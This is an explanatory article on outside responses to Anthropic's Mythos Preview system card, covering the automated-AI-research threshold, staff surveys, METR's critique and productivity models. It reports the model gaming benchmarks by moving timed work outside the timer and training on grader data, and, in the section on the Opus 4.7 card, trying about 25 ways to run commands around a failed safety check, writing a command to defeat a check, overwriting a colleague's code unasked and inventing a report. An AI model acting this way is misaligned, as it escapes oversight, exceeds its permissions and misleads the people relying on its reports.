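# Outside commentary on Anthropic's Mythos Preview findings about automating AI research

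## What did Anthropic report, and who responded?

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic staff had used an early version since 24 February. The company did not release the model generally because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Instead, Anthropic offered access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. Those skills caused much of the alarm about the model. Bloggers, forecasters and safety researchers then had a narrower argument about how much of the work of building AI it could take over.

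The worry behind that argument is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better AI systems that speed it up further. Anthropic thinks such a loop could make the other dangers it tracks, including sabotage and new biological weapons, develop very quickly.

Anthropic published its assessment in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and risks. This one runs to more than 240 pages, about fourteen of which cover autonomy and automated research. Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. That threshold comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary rules on which capabilities require which safeguards and risk reports. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and completely rewrote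 it in February 2026. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic issues a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months. If it releases a markedly stronger model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes the risk assessment, and it used the system card to do this for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the staff member designated to carry out the policy, approve decisions to develop or deploy models based on the risk assessments, and decide how to interpret the rules. For an update like this one, Anthropic's specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the RSO makes the final decision.

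### The threshold

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April 2026, five days before the system card came out. Anthropic commits in it to treating the automated-research threshold as met if it determines that either of two conditions holds.

One is substitution, meaning that Anthropic's models would be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic defines "competitive" as within a factor of 5, which presumably means the AI could cost up to five times as much as the people.

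The other is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research. For this to apply, Anthropic must observe or expect aggregate AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than from more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.

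Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. This is harder than it may sound, because gains multiply from year to year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the "effective" scale of training grows ninefold. Two normal years would therefore bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), and doubling the rate of progress would mean achieving roughly that increase in a single year. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is different, since twice the input does not necessarily give twice the progress.

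The February version of the policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which, as Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page, readers could take to mean either doubled progress in capabilities or doubled productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. It also changed the baseline slightly, from the historical pace of 2018–2024 to the pace it would expect now without much help from AI, though it said that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. Anthropic published two more versions in April and May 2026, and its summaries of them mention no change to this threshold.

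Either substitution or acceleration is enough to cross the threshold, so Anthropic had to rule out both. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic plans, among other things, to log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, to run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and to submit its Risk Reports to at least one disinterested outside expert. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an explanation of the policy by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, lists the work at this threshold among the commitments that bind Anthropic whatever its competitors do. A model that crosses the threshold also counts as "highly capable" under the policy. If Anthropic had such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would have to delay development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic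 risk is contained.

### Why the automated tests no longer helped

For earlier models, Anthropic had relied on a set of automated research tasks as "rule-out" tests. If a model failed them, that was good evidence that it was still some way from the threshold, because it lacked skills it would probably need to speed up real research. Passing did not show whether a model was near the threshold.

Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's tests, as did the models just before it. One task is to speed up a program that trains a language model. Anthropic set the threshold at a 4-fold speedup, which it equates with four to eight hours of human work. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, averaged about 17-fold, its successor Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 34-fold, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. Another task is to speed up a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of low-level code). Anthropic equates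 a 300-fold speedup on this task with 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview's best result was 399-fold.

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview exceeds the thresholds for top human performance on all the tasks. In the published scores, however, the model passed 77.2% of the complex tests on a task that involves writing a compiler for a new programming language, short of the 90% that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of work. Anthropic wrote that the suite of tasks "no longer provides evidence" that capabilities fall short of the thresholds of interest, and it did not use the scores in its determination.

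A second problem with the high scores was that the model sometimes cheated in ways Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In the language-model task, it moved the real computation into a function that ran outside the timed portion, so the timer measured little more than a lookup. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the runs its checks had flagged, and people reviewed the top-scoring runs.

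As early as November 2025, when Opus 4.5 appeared, Hjalmar Wijk pointed out in a Twitter thread that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, and that the company had provided very little evidence against an imminent speed-up. A user called wunan shared the thread on the discussion forum LessWrong. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

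### The survey and the officer's judgment

With the tests exhausted, Anthropic surveyed people who used the model every day about its strengths and limitations, and 18 responded. Anthropic also asked them whether the model was already a "drop-in replacement" for staff at L4, the company's entry-level grade for research scientists and engineers. One of the 18 thought it was. Four gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory and lets it carry on through a long task.

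Anthropic suspected that both numbers would have been lower if it had discussed the answers with the respondents. Such a "clarifying dialogue" had lowered them for the previous model, but Anthropic did not hold one this time, so the published figures are the raw answers.

Staff also named the areas in which the model fell short of an L4:

- managing itself through ambiguous tasks that last a week
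- understanding the organisation's priorities
- taste, roughly a sense of which ideas and results are worth pursuing
- verification, or checking its own work
- following instructions
- epistemics, or matching its confidence to its evidence

An entry-level job is a much lower bar than the threshold, which concerns Anthropic's whole research staff. The L4 question resembles a separate threshold that the policy had from March 2025 until the February 2026 rewrite, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic nonetheless called the answers consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in L4, and with the model's help not putting the company on course to make two years of AI progress in one.

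"Consistent with" is modest wording, and the survey was supporting evidence. Anthropic's main reason was its staff's experience of using the model extensively in their daily work and exploring which parts of that work they could hand over. Based on that experience, Anthropic said the model "does not seem close" to being able to replace its researchers and engineers, especially the more senior ones. It described this as a qualitative judgment by the RSO, based on the officer's interactions with employees and observation of how research at the company was going. Anthropic considered the decision an informed one but admitted that its basis is "inherently difficult" to make clear, because the model does so well on any task that is defined and checkable enough to serve as a formal test.

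Anthropic gave three examples of failures from internal use. In one, a user asked for a tutorial on optimising code for a particular chip and caught four factual errors, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model gave two confident but contradictory answers on whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. It does, but the model ran the quick test that confirmed this only when the user asked. In the third, which began as a request to make some code faster, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. Anthropic chose these examples from internal reports of problems because it considered them representative and easy to share. They come from several versions of the model, and Claude helped find and summarise them, with people checking the result.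 Anthropic did not believe that better prompting or feedback would generally fix faults of this kind, which several full-time employees had been working on for months.

All of that mainly concerns whether the model could replace researchers. A model could in principle double the pace of progress without replacing anyone if it were extraordinarily good at a few important tasks. Anthropic considered this unlikely by default. It argued that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a dramatic speed-up would require either abilities broad enough to fill many senior research jobs or extreme and consistently useful skills in the core of AI research. It expected that its staff would notice the latter. Technical staff had reported being about four times as productive with the model as without AI, and Anthropic's models had lately been improving faster than before,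 but the company argued that neither finding amounted to AI doubling the pace of progress.

Anthropic ultimately concluded that Mythos Preview does not cross the threshold, but said it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

### The respondents

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards as they appear, gave the most thorough reading. In *Claude Mythos*, he went through the document almost section by section and discussed the threshold, the survey and the RSO's judgment. He thought Anthropic was probably right, but was "not as confident as I would like".

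Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. His post there, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, discusses what Anthropic meant by the productivity figure, whether to believe it, and how large such a gain would have to be to double AI progress.

METR, which tests how well advanced models work autonomously, is less of an outsider than the others. It and the research group Epoch AI examined Mythos Preview before release, and Anthropic took their findings into account in its own assessment. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and, separately, how much more valuable their output was. METR described the survey as larger and more detailed than surveys like Anthropic's.

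In July 2026, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much more Anthropic's researchers get done, based on the amount of code they produce. The modelling assumptions and conclusion are his own, and others at METR disagree with them. Claude checked the mathematics, but no other person did.

The forecasting writers focused on the speed of improvement. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, asks whether the jump to Mythos Preview was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. In a later post, *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that the model does not break the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models, although he regarded that ability as effectively a break in itself.

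## Do the survey and the officer's judgment show that the model cannot replace a junior researcher?

The survey alone does not show that the model cannot replace a junior researcher. Anthropic wrote only that the answers were "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a drop-in L4, and Mowshowitz objected that they may be just as consistent with the opposite. One of the 18 respondents thought the model could already do an entry-level researcher's job. That result could mean that this person was wrong, or that the other 17 held the model to too high a standard or hadn't yet learned to use it well.

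To rule the model out, Anthropic would need answers that would be surprising if the model were a drop-in L4. Mowshowitz thought these answers would not be surprising in that case, but his key sentence contains an error. He asked whether the results were inconsistent with the model "not being" a drop-in L4, which reverses Anthropic's question. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the post, *Claude Mythos the System Card*, pointed out the stray "not", and the argument is sound without it. Mowshowitz concluded that Opus 4.6 had been ruled out as a drop-in L4, but that Mythos Preview had been neither ruled out nor ruled in.

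His second objection was that Anthropic answered by pointing to seniors when the test is for juniors. This is a fair complaint about the L4 question, but it doesn't apply to the threshold in version 3.1 of the policy, which concerns Anthropic's whole research staff. Seniors are relevant to that threshold because a model that could do every L4's job but no senior's job would not meet the substitution condition.

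The L4 question is therefore a stricter check than the substitution condition requires. If a model can't replace entry-level staff, it can't replace everyone, and Anthropic needs no further argument. Even if the model might be able to replace entry-level staff, Anthropic can still argue that it can't replace senior staff. Mowshowitz's first objection leaves the company relying on this second argument, which is weaker but still viable.

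Mowshowitz also thought that a test of direct replacement puts any substitute at a disadvantage. He pointed out that an L4 couldn't replace Mythos Preview either. Jobs at Anthropic developed around what people are good at, so a model could be far more useful than a new graduate on most of the work and still fail because it loses track of a vague project after a few days. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence about how much the model speeds up research. The policy's acceleration condition covers that speedup, and neither of the two counts Anthropic published from the survey measures it directly.

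Anthropic nonetheless said the survey answers were consistent with the company not being on track to make two years of progress in one. Mowshowitz asked what the baseline was and whether it meant a world with no AI coding tools. The policy's baseline is the pace of progress without much help from AI, which roughly answers his question.

### METR's review of the previous survey

Anthropic had used a similar survey for Opus 4.6, and METR was already examining it when the Mythos Preview system card came out. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models pose very little risk by automating research, an argument based mainly on the answers of 16 staff. METR says the review does not apply to Mythos Preview, but it is still useful for judging the later survey because Anthropic let METR see the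 earlier questions.

METR considered the most important question to be whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in L4 within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer Anthropic offered was "unlikely", which it defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. That is a serious problem for a company trying to show that something is very unlikely, and METR rated it a significant issue.

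METR also thought the wording might nudge people towards low answers, though it rated this as a minor problem. The survey's title mentioned "ASL 4", a stricter level of safeguards under Anthropic's older policy, and respondents read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table whose heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

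Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic messaged only those five directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to Anthropic, the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of these conversations, but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure.

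One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so METR considered Anthropic's phrase "none of the participants" inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, and one had answered a different question. METR left this objection out of the final version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

More broadly, METR doubted that staff can answer such questions well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people judge AI's effect on their own work accurately. It was especially sceptical of guesses about the best a model could do with better tools when the respondents hadn't used it for long.

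METR also objected to the structure of the argument, because AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it. For example, AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only choose the direction. Anthropic did at least address this possibility in the Mythos Preview system card.

Despite its objections, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It rated none of the objections critical, meaning severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the key conclusion. But it relied heavily on its own tests of the model and on the fact that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

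That route is harder to take for Mythos Preview. METR tested the model before release, but Anthropic kept it from the general public, so outsiders didn't have months of ordinary use in which they might have noticed it doing a researcher's job. The conclusion about Mythos Preview has to rely more on what Anthropic's own staff saw.

METR recommended that future surveys include an option for a chance below 1%, or let people enter any percentage. It also suggested that Anthropic survey more people, describe what access they had to the model and for how long, and word the questions neutrally. Finally, METR wanted evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency over time or in spending on the inputs to AI research.

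Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. METR described this as part of a process still being piloted, said that no redactions were made, and wants to limit Anthropic's rights in future to redacting sensitive information. The veto is a reason for caution about such reviews in general, because readers might not hear about one that Anthropic had blocked. It is less of a reason to doubt this review, which was published even though it is quite critical.

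### Which problems carry over to Mythos Preview

Anthropic published only a two-paragraph summary of the Mythos Preview survey in the model's system card, without the questions or the answer options. Some of METR's concerns clearly apply to the survey and one clearly doesn't, but the summary doesn't give enough detail to judge others.

| METR's concern | Opus 4.6 survey | Mythos Preview survey |
|---|---|---|
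| Few respondents | 16 | 18 |
| Staff may misjudge what AI can do in their work | Applies | Applies |
| No clear account of respondents' access to the model | Applies | Applies |
| Follow-up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Applies | Does not apply: no follow-up |
| Lowest answer covers everything below 50% | Applies | Unknown |
| Leading title and framing | Applies | Unknown |

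The answer options may have stayed the same, because Anthropic again reported how many people gave the model a 50% chance within three months. If they did, the other 13 or 14 respondents could have put the chance anywhere from zero to just under 50%.

METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements on 25 March, 13 days before the Mythos Preview system card came out. But Anthropic's staff had been using the model since 24 February, so the company may have run the survey before it saw the list. Concluding that Anthropic ignored the advice would be unfair.

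If anyone wants to read a trend into the answers, the small sample matters more than METR's "minor" rating suggests. The following calculations are not Anthropic's or METR's. One respondent in 18 is 5.6%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 27%. If the 18 were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, the share of those staff who considered the model a drop-in L4 could plausibly have been close to zero or more than a quarter. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the respondents, so even that range may understate the uncertainty. Surveying 500 people would give a narrower estimate of how many staff hold this view, but it wouldn't show whether they are right.

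Mowshowitz noticed that nobody had considered Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement, while one person now thought Mythos Preview was. These counts aren't comparable, because the Opus 4.6 count came after Anthropic followed up with respondents and the Mythos Preview count came before. Before the follow-up, 5 of 16 respondents (31%) had given a higher-risk answer about Opus 4.6. The equivalent figure for Mythos Preview is at most 5 of 18 (28%), counting the person who thought the model already qualified and the four who gave it even odds. If that person was also one of the four, the figure is 4 of 18 (22%).

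The raw answers therefore show no clear rise in concern between the two models. There may still have been one, since the questions may have differed and samples this small would reveal only a very large change. The comparison does undermine Mowshowitz's claim that Opus 4.6 was a clear "rule-out" while Mythos Preview was not. If the survey ruled out Opus 4.6, it did so only after Anthropic went back to the five people who disagreed.

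### The evidence behind the officer's judgment

In the system card, Anthropic called user reports "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable", and it based its conclusion mainly on the officer's judgment. Outsiders can't inspect that judgment directly, but they can inspect the three failures Anthropic published to illustrate it.

In the tutorial case, the most basic error was that the central argument didn't matter. The model had read the relevant code but hadn't checked what Anthropic's production models used. It also made up a function, and it mistook a training run's target for its progress and announced that the run had finished.

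In the case about Anthropic's programming interface, the model supported its incorrect second answer with an outdated line of documentation that it recalled from memory.

The third case is the most worrying for anyone who wants to hand research to a model. While rerunning identical code, Mythos Preview noted a typical time of 7.58 microseconds, yet it recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, a 1.4% improvement. Anthropic describes that run as roughly two standard deviations from the norm. Ordinary random noise produces a run that fast about once in 44 tries, so a hundred runs of the same code should include about two. The notes even called the run a "lucky measurement". A junior researcher who reported it as progress would need more training in statistics.

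Mowshowitz accepted that a skilled person would never make mistakes like these, but he wasn't sure how much we can learn from them. Anthropic picked the examples and gave no rates, and a company defending a conclusion could find three bad sessions for almost any model or employee. Still, the model in these examples lacked the habit of checking its work and acting on what it found. In the first two, it could find the right answer once somebody asked the right question, and in the third it had already written down why its result meant nothing. Someone else had to make it check and act, and a drop-in replacement is supposed to work without such a person.

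An independent test gives this reading some support. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos Preview to external partners, whom it did not name, and they tested it on an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution depends on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four, while Opus 4.6 found two. (Mowshowitz credited this test to METR and Epoch AI, but Anthropic describes its work with the unnamed partners separately.) The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, build and test what the model found. They considered the insights genuine and dependent on an understanding of algorithms.

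This is the best evidence in the system card that the model might be able to do a junior's work, but it could overstate or understate the model's ability. The time estimate comes from people working on a simplified version of the problem, because nobody measured how long the insights themselves take. The problem was also unusually suitable for AI because it was well defined, gave clear and fairly quick feedback on whether an idea worked, and depended little on other code or earlier research. Much of a researcher's week is not spent on problems like that. On the other hand, the testers gave the model very little time, so it might have done better with more.

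The model did not find the fifth insight or complete the task. Besides the lack of time, the testers blamed poor judgment about the quality of its own ideas, too little testing of hypotheses, and overconfident conclusions. Anthropic's staff had made nearly the same complaints, about taste, verification and epistemics. Because the two groups looked at different work, their agreement is stronger evidence than a few more survey answers would be. It makes Anthropic's view that the model was not yet a drop-in L4 the more likely one, though it doesn't show how far off the model was.

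### The extended survey

On 16 April, nine days after the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had conceded the new model was weaker than Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 system card contains an extended staff survey about Mythos Preview, which Mowshowitz discussed in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026).

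By his account, most respondents did not expect Mythos Preview to become a full drop-in L4 within three months. They put its chances of handling week-long ambiguous tasks at almost 50/50 and thought it would probably manage week-long tasks with a clear scope. He was struck by the "extreme gap" between what respondents thought was already here and what they thought likely within three months. He considered a full drop-in L4 an extremely high bar.

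These answers are more informative than a single yes or no because they break the job into parts. Managing a week-long ambiguous task was the first weakness on Anthropic's original list, and the staff now thought it might disappear by the summer. But the answers are forecasts of what better scaffolding could achieve, which is close to the kind of question METR trusted people least to answer. They suggest that staff thought the model was close to being able to do a large part of an L4's work, but they are weak evidence that it would become able to.

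Anthropic published seven more failures of Mythos Preview in the Opus 4.7 system card, and some are worse than the original three. In one, the model was moving code between two places when the automatic safety check that approves its commands stopped working. Over about 70 exchanges, it tried roughly 25 techniques for running commands anyway. It finally tried to save a shortcut in the user's personal settings that would have let it run any command. In another, it tried to overwrite a colleague's shared code without being asked. After a safety check blocked it three times, it wrote a command specifically to defeat the check, and the user caught it. In a third, it invented an elaborate report after a tool returned nothing.

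A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* thought these examples resembled the problems Greenblatt had described in an article arguing that current AIs seem "pretty misaligned". Mowshowitz also took them as serious alignment failures, and wrote that several would get a human employee fired. Such failures matter for replacement too, because a lab can give easier work to a junior researcher with patchy skills, but it can't leave a researcher unsupervised who gets around safety checks and makes up results. These cases support Anthropic's conclusion better than the faulty tutorial does, although they too are selected examples, with no figures for how often they occur.

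Anthropic introduced a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic said that METR's external testing had produced findings consistent with its own assessment. METR could have agreed with the conclusion without accepting the reasoning behind it. It had also agreed with Anthropic about the risk from Opus 4.6 but found the company's evidence inadequate.

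## What does "four times as productive" mean for the pace of AI progress?

Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with no AI help. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was "on the order of 4×". The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product, so a few huge answers raise it less than they would raise an ordinary average. For answers of 2 and 8, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary average is 5.

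Anthropic took the result seriously and said it was consistent with its own experience of the model. But it argued that overall progress had sped up much less, partly because researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. Anthropic combined the fourfold figure with its estimates of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and got an overall progress multiplier below its threshold of 2. It estimated that the productivity uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger to reach that threshold. It did not publish the calculation.

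Greenblatt thought that the fourfold productivity figure was probably too high, and that if it was right, Anthropic was much closer to doubling the pace of progress than it claimed.

### What staff might have meant by "productive"

Anthropic did not say in the system card exactly what it had asked. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt listed four things that "productivity uplift" could mean. A bakery that buys a machine for shaping dough can illustrate them, with invented numbers:

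- **Serial labor acceleration** is how much faster everyone would have to work, at everything from shaping loaves to ordering flour, for the bakery to do equally well without the machine. The owner might say 1.5 times.
- **Parallel labor acceleration** is how many times as many similar staff the bakery would need without the machine. This might be 2, because extra people are less useful than faster people.
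- **Current work acceleration** is how much longer last week's output would have taken by hand. This could be 4, because the bakery now sells plaited loaves that nobody would have bothered to shape by hand.
- **The share of work done by the machine** might be 90%, if it shapes nine loaves out of ten.

All four numbers could be true of the same bakery in the same week. Greenblatt cares most about serial labor acceleration. If Anthropic's 4 means that, the company would be equally happy with no AI and technical employees who each did four hours of work per hour without burning out. He thought this very unlikely.

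In METR's May 2026 survey, estimates of AI's effect depended on whether the question was about speed or value. Between February and April, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the medians on three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4x to 2x.

In METR's example of how the two can differ, an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't speed up anything else. The academic's average speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website adds almost nothing to the research. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents may be answering this way, by thinking about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI.

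If Anthropic's staff overstated their gains in the same proportion as METR's respondents, the fourfold gain would shrink to between 1.9 and 2.7 times. This is a rough estimate, and METR did not make the adjustment itself. Most of its respondents did not work at leading AI companies, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. In the two cases where it could see the resulting work, it was confident that the person had overstated the gain.

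### Greenblatt's estimate and what he wanted from Anthropic

Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview's serial labor acceleration was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He had put Opus 4.5 at around 1.3. He stressed that he had low confidence in these guesses, and said he thought well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully believed the figure was closer to 1.5 than to 4. When a reader asked about the basis for his scepticism, he mentioned talking to Anthropic employees and using the model himself. Outsiders can't check that evidence or Anthropic's survey.

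If the figure had really been 4, his median estimate for an "automated coder", roughly an AI that can take over all of an AI company's coding, would have moved from 4 years away to 1.3, and his median for AI matching people at AI research from 5 years to 2.5. Most of the change would have come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought, and comparatively little from expecting faster progress afterward.

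This is why he objected to how little Anthropic had published. The figure was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model sped up research, and outsiders couldn't try the model. He asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to say so if the survey was low-effort. He also wanted precisely defined estimates from the company and from key people, such as its co-founder Jared Kaplan.

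Ideally, he wrote, a third party would run such surveys in the same way at every AI company. He would rather hear from employees who understand the different kinds of uplift than from a representative sample. METR similarly recommends asking managers or people who study productivity. Both suggestions would probably improve the answers, but they would also make it easier for a company to select respondents whose views it already knows, so an outside party would have to choose them.

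In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic published more about the uplift survey and how it interpreted the results. Greenblatt added a note to his post saying he appreciated this. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. If so, the fourfold figure comes from far more people than the 18 who answered the question about replacing an L4, but a larger sample doesn't make the survey question less ambiguous.

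### How much faster would AI progress be?

To convert labor acceleration into overall progress, Greenblatt used a simple model with two steps. The first gives the speed of AI research:

research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If people work twice as fast and have twice the computing power for experiments, research goes twice as fast. If only the people speed up, the gain is smaller. If labor becomes four times as productive and compute is unchanged, research speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15.

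The second step accounts for progress that doesn't come from research. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. The overall progress multiplier is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75. For overall progress to double, research would have to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labor acceleration of about 5.3.

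So if the 4 were a true serial labor acceleration, Anthropic would need only about a third more to double the pace of progress, and not ten times more. A labor acceleration of 40 would give a multiplier of about 5.4 in the same model. (Greenblatt did not calculate that figure, and he trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30 times.)

The results depend heavily on the exponents, and Greenblatt was unsure of them. He also considered labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, with the rest of the weight on compute. The table applies his model to exponents of 0.3, 0.55 and 0.7. He published only the results for fourfold productivity and for the doubling point, at an exponent of 0.55.

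| Serial labor acceleration | Overall progress, labor exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 40 | 2.35 | 5.40 | 9.15 |
| Needed to double progress | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's claim that doubling requires an uplift of about 40 implies a labor exponent of about 0.25 in this model, which is below even Greenblatt's low alternative. He also cited the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which he understood to require a labor acceleration of around 8. With an exponent of 0.7, a true uplift of 4 would be more than enough for a doubling.

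Anthropic's number could be defended by assuming that labor is a poorer substitute for computing power. Greenblatt's formula lets extra labor make up for scarce compute fairly easily, and he acknowledged that this might stop being true for very large increases. If the two are harder to substitute for each other, compute limits how much extra labor can speed up research. With an elasticity of substitution of about 0.56, instead of the 1 in Greenblatt's formula, and his weights unchanged, 40 times the labor would almost exactly double the overall pace of progress. A true fourfold increase in labor would still make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

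Greenblatt also left out diminishing returns. His model describes the speed of research at a given moment, while Anthropic's threshold is for progress over a year, during which the easier discoveries run out. Diminishing returns, which Anthropic also mentions, would raise the required uplift above 5.3, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they would raise it anywhere near 40 without seeing the company's calculation.

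The last possibility is that Anthropic never meant the 40 as serial labor acceleration. If it meant only that progress might double once a loosely worded survey returned an answer of 40, Greenblatt did not object, except that he thought the company should have made this clear. But the tenfold gap would then be little help in estimating how much better the models have to get.

### Bottlenecks and self-reports

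Several readers thought that 4 might be an accurate average of what individuals experienced but a poor guide to the company's overall productivity. One argued that speeding up the slowest part of a process only helps until something else becomes the slowest part. Suppose a project takes two weeks of coding and then two weeks of waiting for an experiment. If coding goes four times as fast, the project takes two and a half weeks instead of four, a speedup of 1.6. The programmer might still report a 4, and taking a geometric mean of the responses wouldn't correct for that. Such reports are particularly likely soon after people get a new model, when they clearly remember the tasks that used to fill the day but are less aware of the new bottlenecks.

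Others replied that bottlenecks can change. A company can move people and money to whatever is holding it up, or change the process to rely less on the slow step. It may also get more out of each round of experiments by preparing them better. These are good reasons to expect the company's gain to grow over time, but Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for only about six weeks when the system card came out. Another reply accepted the bottleneck argument but doubted that it was the main reason serial labor acceleration was below 4.

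The other common objection was that people misjudge their own productivity. In METR's trial in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience with AI, which is much less of a problem at Anthropic. The models have also improved enormously since then. The trial is a good reason to distrust a self-reported fourfold gain, but it doesn't show how large the real gain is.

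One reader complained that the sceptics would probably reject a fourfold claim whatever Anthropic published, and reasonably asked what would convince them. Greenblatt partly answered this by saying how a credible measurement would change his forecasts and what sort of survey he would trust. People who dismiss all surveys haven't said what they would accept instead.

Anthropic's earlier figures also suggest a large gap between staff estimates and overall progress. In its survey on Opus 4.6, 16 people reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%. The mean gain was 152% (2.52 times as productive) and the median was 100% (twice as productive). One reader calculated that the rise from 2.52 to 4 made Mythos Preview 59% better on this measure. The like-for-like increase may be larger, because 2.52 is an ordinary mean and the geometric mean of the same answers would be lower. However, the two surveys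 probably reached different people, and METR had found serious faults in other parts of the Opus 4.6 survey.

Also in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave "maybe" a 15–20% total speedup, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant overall progress, that corresponds to a serial labor acceleration of roughly 1.45 to 1.6 in Greenblatt's model. That range is well below the 2.52 from the staff survey and very close to Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Amodei was speaking off the cuff and didn't define "total speedup", but his estimate makes it harder to read the survey answers as serial labor acceleration.

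### An estimate from merged code

In July, Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift from code output instead of self-reported productivity. He defined uplift in the same way as Greenblatt's serial labor acceleration. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI speeds up only the coding. In the simplest version of his model, research output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much research. The exponent of 0.5 accounts for the fact that researchers still have to think, plan experiments and write at their old speed.

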